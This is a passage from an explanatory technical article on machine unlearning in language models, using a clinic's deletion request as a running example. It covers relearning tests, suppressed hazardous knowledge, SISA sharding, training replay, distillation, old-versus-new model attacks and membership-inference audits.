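A person who checked ten answers without seeing the scores agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. The other three were two wrong answers counted as leaks and a correct answer that scored 0.190, just below the threshold. The researchers also cite a correlation of 0.924 between the leakage scores and ROUGE-L. This isn't very reassuring, because a scoring model that mostly rewarded similar wording would also be expected to produce a high correlation.

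A model trained on the other 198 authors would have learned that wording too. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the forgotten and retained authors in TOFU come from the same procedure and the same list of attributes, such as birthplace, genre and awards. The model could therefore write a sentence about any author's parents that closely resembles the reference. Repeated attempts would also help it. If each attempt had a 30% chance of passing the threshold by luck, at least one of five would pass 83% of the time.

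The success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the rate for a model that never saw the two authors. Let u be the edited model's success rate, o the original model's and r the rate for a model trained only on the retain set. The share of the original advantage that survives unlearning is

(u − r) / (o − r)

The study gives u = 74.7% for SimNPO and o = 87.5%, but not r. The values of r below are invented:

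| Invented success rate without the authors | Share surviving SimNPO |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 27% |

The researchers could probably have measured r with little extra work, since Forget Quality already requires a model trained without the forgotten authors. *Cascade* (2026) includes a retrained model in its results for the same version of Llama and the same number of forgotten authors.

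### Relearning and the four kinds of forgetting

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the edited model and check whether the unlearned material returns. This can reveal information that no question would elicit, because the edit may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer anything properly.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses relearning to sort the effects of unlearning into four regimes, according to whether forgetting is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance on the retain set also collapses, and reversible if relearning restores performance on the forget set almost to its original level. The examples below are for Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, on research abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

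| Regime | Example | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent with predictions kept close to the original | 71.0% | about 77% | 58.5% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent in small steps | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | The same, with steps six times as large | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
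| Seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic | 50 requests, editing only the most influential weights | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% |

In the second row, the model seemed to have lost nearly everything, but relearning on the forget set also raised its accuracy on the retain set from 6.2% to 65.0%. Those few texts couldn't have taught it everything it needed for the retain set, so most of its general ability must have survived the edit.

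The researchers also measured how far unlearning had moved the model's activations from their original positions. In the second row, the average distance was 11.5 before relearning and 1.4 after. With the larger steps, it was 133 before and 105 after. A large distance before relearning was therefore a sign that the model wouldn't recover.

The last row looks like successful deletion, but its relearning test was easier to pass. For the other three rows, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set. For the last, they fine-tuned it on unrelated text and, in a similar test, on half of the retain set. The fairest comparison would have used forget-set data here too, since even a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Xu and colleagues call the result "seemingly irreversible", which seems right. Calling it non-catastrophic is more generous, given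 that accuracy on the retain set fell by 14 points.

### When the test teaches the answer

Fine-tuning a model on the forget set teaches it that data, whether or not any of it remained after unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues make this objection to several common tests in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. If the clinic trains its edited model on Keller's note and the model then outputs her diagnosis, it may have learned the diagnosis from that training.

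Xu and colleagues' results hint at this. In the second row of the table, accuracy on the forget set rose to 80.0%, slightly above its 78.9% before unlearning. Restoring old knowledge can't by itself explain a score higher than the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may make the later training more effective, but extra training on the same texts is a simpler explanation.

Feng and colleagues also found that results vary a lot between tasks and that many tests rely on spurious correlations. They conclude that existing tests can either overstate or understate how well unlearning worked. One of their two recommendations is to add as little information as possible during the test. (The other is to consider which task the test uses.)

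One way to follow the first recommendation is to split the forgotten facts into two groups, train the model on one and ask it about the other. This works only if nobody could deduce the second group from the first. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an experiment in which accuracy on the facts left out of this training returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Most of those facts must therefore still have been in the model in some form.

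### Recovery from unrelated training data

Even data about something else can bring forgotten material back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover their full names. They compared two kinds of fine-tuning data:

- other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember

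The questions about different authors worked better with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on those questions brought back forgotten names, while updates on the questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing.

This is stronger evidence than the altered questions provide, because an answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, which a model that had never seen it would almost never produce by chance, and the more successful data didn't include the forgotten names. The less successful data did include them, so adding the information didn't help in this case.

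The researchers attribute the effect to sentence structure. Questions with the same form as the forgotten ones change the weights in a similar direction, even when they concern other people. They measured similarity by the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. On a scale where 1 means identical, the name questions scored 0.45 and the questions about the forgotten authors scored 0.23. In an earlier test with Harry Potter trivia, even mock-Latin filler text recovered about as much as descriptions of the character.

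To fix this, they paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so the edit doesn't depend on one form of sentence. They report that this made recovery harder and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same effect in networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network had two layers and learned a few logical rules, such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers erased one rule and then fine-tuned the network for up to 60 passes through the data. The table shows the median number of passes until the network detected the erased rule at least 80% of the time.

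| Method | Trained on the erased rule | Trained on all the rules | Trained only on the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never got there) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never got there) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the rule, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples without the rule.

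Gradient ascent and task vectors left the pattern of weights almost unchanged, but the distilled network's pattern was completely different. When the researchers fine-tuned the task vector networks on other rules, at least 96% of the average weight movement ran along the same line as the original edit. Random drift would have gone in many directions, so the training was probably reversing the edit. The researchers leave open whether the same thing happens in large language models, which are much more complicated.

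### Restoring internal features

Instead of training a model further, researchers can change its activations while it runs. In the tests on image classifiers described earlier, Jang and Lee used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, and looked for the features most specific to one class, such as birds. For each one, they calculated

new value = edited value + 10 × (original value − edited value)

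If a feature has a value of 1.0 in the original model and 0.2 in the edited one, the test sets it to 8.2. The test therefore uses information from the original model to make the feature about eight times as strong as it was originally.

Jang and Lee also tried this on a model retrained without any of the bird pictures, and it started recognizing 95.7% to 99.6% of birds, depending on the layer they changed. They attribute this to pretraining, since both models began as a network trained on a large collection of photographs, and retraining on nine classes left what it had already learned about birds in place. That may explain why the model had features for birds, but not why it labeled them "bird", a label the retraining examples never used. The strong signal copied from the original model may account for much of the result.

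If even a retrained model shows nearly full recovery, similar recovery in an edited model can't prove that the edit failed. The only method with no recovery at any layer resets some of the layers. Jang and Lee count that as effective deletion, but the reset may also have stopped the copied features from working.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made much smaller changes to language models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. According to 凤凰网, 14 of 23 edited models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. But some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter from A to D.

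In several models, the researchers reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the correct answers ranked first again. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of that information must already have been in the edited model. This is better evidence of suppression than the bird experiment because the test added so little information.

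### The control a relearning test needs

Relearning tests are still useful despite Feng and colleagues' objection, but the clinic has to run the same test on a model trained only on the retain set. Both models will learn Keller's diagnosis with enough training, but the unlearned model should learn it sooner if it still has some trace of it.

Here are invented results for two edited models and a retain-only model. The clinic fine-tunes all three on Keller's note with the same settings and counts how many questions about her each one answers correctly after various numbers of steps.

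| Fine-tuning steps | Edited model A | Edited model B | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 80% | 21% | 20% |
| 20 | 92% | 54% | 52% |
| 40 | 96% | 80% | 80% |

All three models look the same at the start, and after 40 steps all three answer most of the questions. A test that reported only the last row would suggest that both edits had failed. The difference is in the speed. If T is the number of steps a model needs to reach 80%, then

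saving = 1 − T(edited) / T(retain-only)

Model A saves 1 − 10/40 = 75% of the steps, so it had probably kept much of what it learned from the note. Model B saves nothing. Kodama and colleagues' small networks allow a rough version of the same comparison. The network unlearned by gradient ascent needed 7 passes to learn the erased rule, while the distilled network needed 17, so the saving is about 59%. The comparison is rough because the distilled network isn't quite a retain-only model, since it learned from a network that knew the rule.

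Training speed also varies from run to run. If ten retain-only models needed between 35 and 45 steps, an edited model that took 37 would fall within that range, but one that took only 10 would suggest that it had kept some of what it was meant to unlearn.

An edit that slows all of a model's learning can hide how much faster the model relearns deleted material. Suppose a third edited model needs 30 steps to learn Keller's note, only 25% fewer than the retain-only model's 40. The clinic then trains both models on an invented patient's note that neither has seen. The retain-only model again takes 40 steps, but the edited model takes 60 because the edit has made it slower to learn anything. The edited model therefore learned Keller's note in half the time it needed for the new one.

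The clinic can also train both models on other patients' notes in the same format, which contain nothing about her. If the edited model then gives her diagnosis 40% of the time and the retain-only model gives it 3% of the time, the difference can't have come from the new notes. This is probably the most convincing test, although failing to recover anything wouldn't prove that the information was gone.

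Researchers can use similar controls to check the measures. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 measures on models that handle both images and text, some of which had been trained on the relevant information. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Forget Quality also uses, was the best at distinguishing those models from the rest. But it was less reliable after further training or quantization, so a good Forget Quality score may not predict what relearning will reveal.

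These controls are fairly easy to run when the model learned the forgotten material during fine-tuning, as with TOFU. The clinic would only have to repeat the fine-tuning without Keller's note. The controls are much harder to run for hazardous knowledge, which a model usually learns during its general training, so researchers studying it have to rely on smaller models or on tests that add very little information.

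### How this differs from a Cassandra zombie

Keller's row returned in Cassandra because node 3 still had an intact copy, but an edited model has no such row to copy. Further training changes the model's weights again, and it may then produce her diagnosis, part of it, or something that only sounds right. Resetting neurons to their values in the original model is closer to what happens in Cassandra, because those values come from a copy that the edit did not change.

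Anyone who finds Keller's diagnosis in a Cassandra table can be confident that somebody stored it there, because Cassandra doesn't fill in missing rows with plausible guesses the way a language model often fills in missing facts.

Completing repairs within the grace period prevents zombies, but an edited model has no equivalent point after which forgotten data can't return. If the clinic updates its model every month with new visit notes, those notes will probably have the same format as Keller's, and in Yoon, Hong and colleagues' experiment, it was data in the same format that brought the forgotten names back.

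## Rewriting a model without the deleted data

Cassandra removes a deleted row when compaction writes a new file without it. The clinic can likewise train a new model on the notes it still has and destroy the old one. For a large model, this is like rewriting a whole database to remove one row. Some methods rewrite only part of the model, but those that give an exact result work only if the clinic prepared for deletions before training.

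### Training in shards

The best-known method is SISA training (short for "sharded, isolated, sliced, and aggregated"), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. The clinic would use it like this:

1. It divides the notes at random into equal shards, say 20, with each note in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information during training.
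3. To make a prediction, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities.
4. When Keller asks for deletion, it removes her note from its shard and retrains only that shard's model.

The other 19 models were not trained on her note, so they can stay as they are. The result is exact unlearning, but only when compared with another set of 20 models trained without her note, not with a single model trained on everyone else's notes.

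The clinic can save more time by dividing each shard into slices. It trains on slice 1 and saves a copy of the model, then trains on slices 1 and 2 and saves another copy, and so on. Suppose there are 50 slices and Keller's note is in slice 40. The clinic goes back to the copy it saved after slice 39 and repeats the later stages without the note, which is about 39% of the shard's training. If her note is in slice 1, it has to start from the beginning. On average, slicing saves at most a third of the work, because the late stages use nearly all the data and take the longest.

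The clinic also has to destroy the copies of the model it saved from slice 40 onward, because her note influenced them. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, there are 1,000 copies in total, which take up 14 terabytes if the model has seven billion weights at two bytes each.

### What ten deletions cost

With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. Ten deletions rarely fall in the same shard. If the clinic handles K requests together, the expected share of the data it has to retrain on is about

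1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

where S is the number of shards. Each shard has a 95% chance of avoiding any one request, so it has a 0.95¹⁰ = 60% chance of avoiding all ten. The other 40% of shards, about eight of the 20, need retraining.

| Requests | Shards affected | Retraining, all requests together | Retraining, one request at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 13 | 64% | 100% |
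| 60 | 19 | 95% | 300% |

The last row shows why Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit disappears at about three requests per shard. By then, nearly every shard has lost a record, so the clinic would have to retrain nearly all of them.

"Machine Unlearning" reports tests of SISA on several classification tasks, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number pictures 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. That roughly fits the formula, since 39 random deletions affect about 17 of the 20 shards.

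On ImageNet, top-five accuracy, the share of photos for which the right category was among the model's top five guesses, also fell by 19.45 points. This is probably because each shard gets only 64 of the about 1,280 photos in each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data helps a lot. In a test of this method with a smaller set of photographs and ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point.

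The clinic could do the same by fine-tuning 20 copies of a public language model on a few hundred notes each. *SoK* mentions later work that trains only small add-on modules (adapters) for each shard, so retraining takes less computation. But the clinic would still have to combine 20 models' predictions to generate each word, and Bourtoule and colleagues tested only classifiers.

If the clinic knows who is likely to ask for deletion, it can put those patients' data in the same few shards, so that the others rarely need retraining. In a simulation with three countries whose residents made requests at different rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one point. The researchers warn that it could make predictions less fair, because people from groups that a model treats badly may be more likely to ask for deletion.

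### Waiting for the next rewrite

Handling requests in batches is similar to delaying compaction. Each rewrite removes more deleted records, but those records stay in use for longer. If the clinic gets one request a week and retrains every ten weeks, it does 40% of a full training run instead of the 50% it would do by retraining after each request. The saving is small, and Keller's note could stay in the model for up to ten weeks. With 60 requests in those ten weeks, batching saves about two thirds of the work.

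A tombstone hides a row from queries while the row waits for compaction. A model has no equivalent by default, and can keep producing Keller's diagnosis until the clinic retrains it. With SISA, however, the clinic could take the model for her shard out of the vote as soon as she asks. The remaining 19 models would be slightly less accurate together, but none of them was trained on her note. The clinic could then retrain the missing model by a fixed deadline like Lethe's. This works less well with ten requests, which would take about eight of the 20 models out of service.

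AI companies that train on customers' data may leave out deleted data only when they train their next model. According to Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my data*, when a user withdraws permission for training, the company leaves their chats out of later training runs, but the chats remain in models already trained and runs already started. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that deleted conversations also stay out of future training. This resembles compaction with no deadline, because the new model is trained without the data but the old one retains it for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

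### When requests depend on the model

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's guarantee can fail when people decide whether to ask for deletion after seeing the model's output. This could easily happen at the clinic, where Keller might ask for deletion because the model had revealed her diagnosis.

The problem comes from the division into shards. SISA divides the records once and keeps that division, but a fresh training run would divide the remaining records again at random. Suppose 20 patients are split evenly between two shards, and the model for shard 1 performs so badly that all ten patients in it ask for deletion. The ten who remain are all in shard 2, whereas a fresh run would have put five in each shard. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) explains that a series of such requests can leave a pattern that would be unlikely if the records were divided again, and that this pattern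 depends on people who are no longer in the data.

Adding random noise to meet a differential privacy standard can reduce this problem, and in the 2021 experiments it lowered the models' accuracy only slightly. For a clinic with occasional requests, the leak is probably small, but calling the unlearning "exact" would still overstate it.

### Replaying the training run

Databases can recover from a crash by replaying a log of changes. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) applies a similar idea to deletion. The clinic goes back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training first reached Keller's note, and repeats every later step without the note. It then has one ordinary model to run instead of 20.

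The repetition has to match the original run in every other respect, so the clinic must keep:

- a 32-byte entry for each small batch of texts, with the random seed, the learning rate, the step number, the number of texts and some error checks
- a list of the record numbers in each batch, in order
- the checkpoints
- the remaining training data
- the same software and the same type of graphics processor

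Suppose Keller's note shared a batch with three others. During the replay, the program replaces her note with a blank text that has a weight of zero, so the other three keep their positions and their random numbers. The program also adds up the losses in each batch instead of averaging them, because averaging over the three remaining notes would raise the weight of each from a quarter to a third.

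Abdullah X calls the result "state-exact", meaning that the weights and the optimizer's stored values match those of a reference run bit for bit. The stored values are running averages of past gradients, which affect the size of later steps. These averages matter if the clinic plans to keep training the model, because two models with the same weights but different averages would soon diverge.

| Model | Records deleted | Original training | Replay |
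|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 1,013 of 20,256, at random | 370 seconds | 311 seconds |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 1,013 of 20,256, at random | 3,183 seconds | 3,136 seconds |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 400 of 4,000 TOFU questions | 1,723 seconds | 1,715 seconds |

All three replays were exact. So were three more on the smallest model, which removed records from the beginning, middle or end of training.

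The reference run is a narrow comparison, though, because it starts from the same checkpoint as the replay, uses mostly the same code, and also replaces the deleted records with blanks. The main difference is that the replay reads a data file that no longer contains those records. The match is therefore good evidence that the process is repeatable and doesn't need the deleted text, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the shared code. When the program instead removed the records and regrouped the rest into full batches, as ordinary retraining might, the weights were different every time. That isn't a failure, because even two ordinary training runs give different weights.

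The blanks may leave a faint trace. A batch with three notes and a blank shows that something was once there, like the gap a deleted file leaves on a disk.

### How much of the run has to be repeated

Replay saves little time unless the deleted records came late in training. If a run goes through the data once and m deleted records are scattered through it at random, the expected share to repeat is about

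m / (m + 1)

Deleting one record means repeating half the training run on average, and deleting ten means repeating 91%. For SISA with 20 shards, the figures are 5% and 40%. If the run goes through the data five times, as in the Llama test, every record appears in the first fifth of the run, so deleting one means repeating 90% of the run on average. In the tests on the smallest Pythia model, the program had to repeat 80% of the steps to remove records from the middle of training, 41% to remove records from near the end, and all of them to remove early or scattered records.

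The experiments also used one graphics processor at a time and covered additional training of existing models. The largest models train on thousands of processors that combine their results in an order that can vary. Abdullah X hasn't shown that replay is exact under those conditions. Replay also can't be applied to a model whose developers didn't keep the log.

For the larger Pythia model, the log took up only 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But it contains the deleted records' numbers, because the replay uses them to find the places to leave blank. Like the key in a Cassandra tombstone, these numbers can reveal whose record the clinic deleted. Abdullah X suggests replacing them with pseudonyms that only someone with a secret key can link to a person.

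The clinic also has to remember the deletion because, if another patient asks for one next month, the new replay must leave Keller out as well. The checkpoints saved after the model trained on her note still reflect it, so the clinic has to replace them with new ones from the replay. Abdullah X tested only single requests, not a series.

In the Llama test, the exact deletion barely changed the model's answers about the forgotten authors. On the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test behind TOFU's Forget Quality score, the original model and the replayed one differed by 1.5 percentage points, while a separately trained model that had never seen those authors differed from both by about 21 points. The deletion probably had little effect because the original training used a very low learning rate and taught the model little about those authors. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from these scores, but they are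 a warning that a behavioral test can't confirm even a deletion that is exact by construction.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Both of these methods need preparation. A clinic that didn't prepare could edit its model with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the edited model's outputs. In this kind of distillation, the model being copied is called the teacher and the new one the student. The student is meant to learn only what appears in the teacher's outputs, and not information that the edit hid but didn't remove.

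Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began by testing whether changing a model's output is enough to erase what it has learned. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model until its output almost perfectly matched the oracle's, and fine-tuned both on Korean. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. But a fresh network trained to imitate the oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Tests with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

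This is strong evidence that the starting weights matter, because the comparison includes a model that never learned the material, a control many relearning tests lack.

In practice nobody has an oracle to copy, so the researchers next used teachers edited with three existing unlearning methods. The students relearned the forgotten material more slowly than their teachers in every case, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained without it. Students relearned it faster when the edit to their teacher had worked poorly.

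Training a student from random weights costs about as much as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model instead of starting over. Each weight becomes

new weight = (1 − α) × edited weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an edited weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 give a damaged weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged network then learns to imitate the edited model. A higher α makes the forgotten material harder to relearn, but the network takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, made the model as resistant to relearning as retraining on filtered data did, in 60% to 80% of the computing time.

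The results were less clear when UNDO was used to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers suspect that they trained the student too briefly, on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

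In Keller's case, saving 20% to 40% of the compute may not justify an inexact result. UNDO is attractive mainly because developers don't have to find every text about, say, dangerous viruses in an enormous collection. The clinic already knows which note to remove, so it could use somewhat more compute to retrain the model and get an exact result. If it uses distillation instead, it should leave Keller's note out of the texts it gives the student model. Lee and colleagues were removing abilities rather than records, and they trained their student models on the original data, including the part to be forgotten.

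### What a copy can inherit

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's errors. Suppose a model retrained without Keller's note would output her correct diagnosis 2% of the time, but the edited teacher still outputs it 6% of the time. The student would also output it 6% of the time, because distillation can discard information that doesn't show in the teacher's output but can't correct that output.

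The teacher's output can also reveal whether a particular record was in its training data. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested this by examining students that had never seen the records in question. For many records, this worked nearly as well as examining the teacher. In one example, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) whether a photo of a red parrot had been in the data, using only predictions about ten other pictures. Most of those pictures had similar red colors but didn't show birds, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to label them "bird".

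Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found much less leakage when they tested for exact text. Their teacher model had memorized 1,955 passages that a smaller model, trained on the same data without distillation, had not. A student the same size as that smaller model could reproduce only 18 of them, or 0.9%. The student was distilled on all of these passages, so one distilled without them might reproduce even fewer.

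These results are compatible, because a student might be unable to recite Keller's note but still behave in a way that shows the note was in the teacher's data. None of the teachers in these two studies had unlearned anything, so leakage after unlearning could be smaller. But an exact guarantee would require proof that the teacher's output contains no trace of Keller, and approximate unlearning doesn't provide that. Borkar and colleagues also found that students trained on text generated by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages as students trained on its probabilities.

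### Comparing the old and new models

Even an exact rewrite can help someone who kept the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, a paper also known as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. Their attacker has both models, or at least the probabilities that both gave for each next word, and knows how the deleted text begins. For each possible next word, the attacker calculates

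score = log(new) + w × (log(old) − log(new))

where "old" and "new" are the two models' probabilities for the word, and w is a setting between 1 and about 2. With w = 2, this is the same as ranking the words by old² / new. Here are invented probabilities for the word after "Maria Keller has":

| Next word | Old model | New model | old² / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | 40% | 42% | 0.38 |
| sarcoidosis | 30% | 2% | 4.5 |

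With the old model alone, the attacker would guess "asthma", a common illness. Comparing the models points to "sarcoidosis" because its probability fell sharply when the clinic removed her note. The attacker ignores words that had an extremely low probability in the old model, since their ratios can be large by chance.

Wu and colleagues tested this on models they had retrained without 10% of the data, and on 1,000 synthetic medical notes. The table shows how often the attack exactly reproduced the rest of a deleted text.

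| Deleted text | New model alone | Old model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU answers, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Synthetic medical notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The first column shows that the retraining worked, because the new model alone reveals almost nothing. In three of the four rows, most of the leak comes from the old model, and adding the new one increases it. The attack therefore doesn't refute exact unlearning, which guarantees something only about the new model. But it shows that releasing a corrected model can make an old copy more dangerous, just as publishing a corrected total lets people calculate the bill that the clinic removed.

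Deleting many records at once may protect individual texts less well than it protects individual bills added into a total. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of deleted data had little effect on the attack. Adding unrelated training data made only a slight difference, even when they added ten times as much as they had removed. Adding noise during retraining stopped most of the extra leakage, but only at levels that ruined the model.

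Approximate unlearning can be even more revealing. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the beginning of the text. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and an edit based on Keller's note can change the lists for the words in that note but leave many others unchanged. Someone with the weights from before and after the edit can therefore see which words to look for. The attack assembles these words into sentences to which the old model assigns a much higher probability than the new one does. It recovered between 61% and 96% of the deleted texts with every word in the right order, depending on the model and the unlearning method. It would probably fail after full retraining, which changes the numbers for practically every word.

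Rewriting a model doesn't change older versions of it, just as rewriting a Cassandra database doesn't change a snapshot taken before the deletion. The snapshot contains Keller's full row, so a thief can read her diagnosis from it alone. The current database would add only the fact that the clinic deleted her row. But an old model may give her diagnosis only some of the time, mixed with plausible mistakes, and having the new model as well helps the thief tell which answer is right.

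*TRACE* points out that companies often keep old models so they can go back to one if a new version fails. The clinic can limit the risk that Keller's note survives in an old model by keeping only checkpoints from before the note first entered training and destroying the later ones once the new model works. If it has already published the old weights, it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

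## Proving a deletion to an auditor

Keller has only the clinic's word that her data is gone, and she or a regulator may ask for proof. The clinic could try to prove four things:

- It recorded her request.
- It ran a particular deletion procedure.
- Its current files, index or model no longer contain her data.
- No other copy exists.

Recording a request and running a procedure are events that can leave records. The other two claims are that something is absent, which is harder to document.

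| Claim | SSTable | Encrypted embedding | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic recorded the request | The tombstone and its timestamp | A signed entry in a deletion log | A signed entry in a deletion log |
| The procedure ran | A compaction log that names the old and new files | The key service's record of destroying the key | A training log, or a cryptographic proof of retraining |
| The current state lacks the data | A search for her key in every file on every node | A check that the stored bytes differ from the original embedding | Only indirect tests |
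| No other copy exists | A list of the backups searched | The same, plus every place that held the encryption key | The same, plus every old checkpoint |

An auditor who searches the SSTables in person gets good evidence about those files, but one who receives a printout has to trust the clinic. If the embedding is encrypted, even searching the files in person proves little, because the bytes look random whether or not the clinic kept the key. The evidence that no other copy exists covers only the places the clinic knows about and discloses.

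### What a signed deletion record proves

The key rotation system that Chakraborttii and colleagues propose in *Ghost Vectors* produces a signed record of each deletion. The program computes a hash of the user's ID, the IDs of the old and new key periods, and the time. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of these values changes, and the program signs it with the company's private key. Anyone with the four values and the matching public key can check that the company signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

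None of the four values depends on the embedding, the encrypted bytes or the encryption key. The clinic could therefore sign a valid record without encrypting anything, or after copying the key to a memory stick. The researchers point out that the record remains valid if the company later removes the encrypted embeddings from disk. But it would also remain valid if the clinic restored Keller's readable embedding from the August backup.

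Adding a hash of the encrypted bytes would tie the record to a particular file, but it wouldn't rule out a copy in another file. The signature therefore proves only that the clinic reported a deletion, with a time that the clinic itself supplied. This is still useful because if a copy turns up two years later, the clinic can't deny having claimed that it destroyed the key.

### How membership inference works

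Auditors usually test a model's behavior because they can't look up Keller's note in it. Membership inference estimates whether a particular example was in the training data. It works because models tend to fit their training examples better than similar examples they weren't trained on.

In the simplest version, the auditor collects some texts that the clinic has unlearned and some that the model never saw, measures the model's error on each, and looks for a threshold that separates the two groups. If no threshold separates them better than guessing would, the unlearning passes. But using one threshold for every text is crude, because a note that reads "Patient well, no change" could have a low error in a model that never saw it, while Keller's unusual diagnosis could have a high error even in a model trained on it.

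A more precise version, the likelihood ratio attack, treats each text separately:

1. The auditor trains many models on data that includes Keller's note, and unlearns the note from each.
2. The auditor trains many more models without the note.
3. For each group, the auditor records the models' scores on the note and fits a bell curve to them.
4. The auditor then scores the note on the clinic's real model and checks which curve fits that score better.

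If f₁ is the height of the "unlearned" curve at the observed score and f₀ is the height of the "never seen" curve, the estimated probability that the clinic unlearned the note is

f₁ / (f₁ + f₀)

Suppose the scores average 2.0 in the unlearned models and 1.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the clinic's model scores 1.8, then f₁ is 0.74, f₀ is 0.22, and the probability is 77%. After perfect unlearning, the two curves would be the same and the probability would always be 50%.

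### A stricter audit

Du, Wang and colleagues argue in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024, presented at ICML 2025) that auditors have been choosing the wrong texts. Auditors usually pick the unlearned and unseen texts at random from the same collection. A good model handles both kinds well, so an auditor may be unable to tell them apart even before unlearning. Being unable to tell them apart afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

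The U-LiRA+ audit uses texts with deliberately wrong labels. For example, the auditor labels "I love this movie so much!" as negative. A model is unlikely to give that answer unless it has trained on the mislabeled text. The auditor adds a random half of these texts to the training data, has the developer unlearn them, and uses the likelihood ratio attack to work out which texts were added.

The researchers tested retraining and four approximate unlearning methods on two language models, each with more than a billion weights, that they had trained to guess a commenter's age or income from synthetic comments. They measured the share of unlearned texts that each audit identified while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of unseen texts. For gradient ascent on one model, the older audit identified 21.01% of the texts before unlearning and 1.63% after. U-LiRA+ still identified 17.23% after unlearning,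 and in some cases it identified more than 70%. Retraining did consistently better than the approximate methods.

The comparison with retraining makes this good evidence that the approximate methods left traces. But mislabeled texts were designed to be a worst case, so the results may overstate how easily an auditor could detect an ordinary clinical note. The tests also covered classification, not text generation.

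U-LiRA+ also requires the auditor to plant texts before training and train many comparison models, so it measures how well a method works in general rather than proving a particular deletion. The clinic could use a method that passed and still forget to include Keller's note.

### When the audit reveals the deletion

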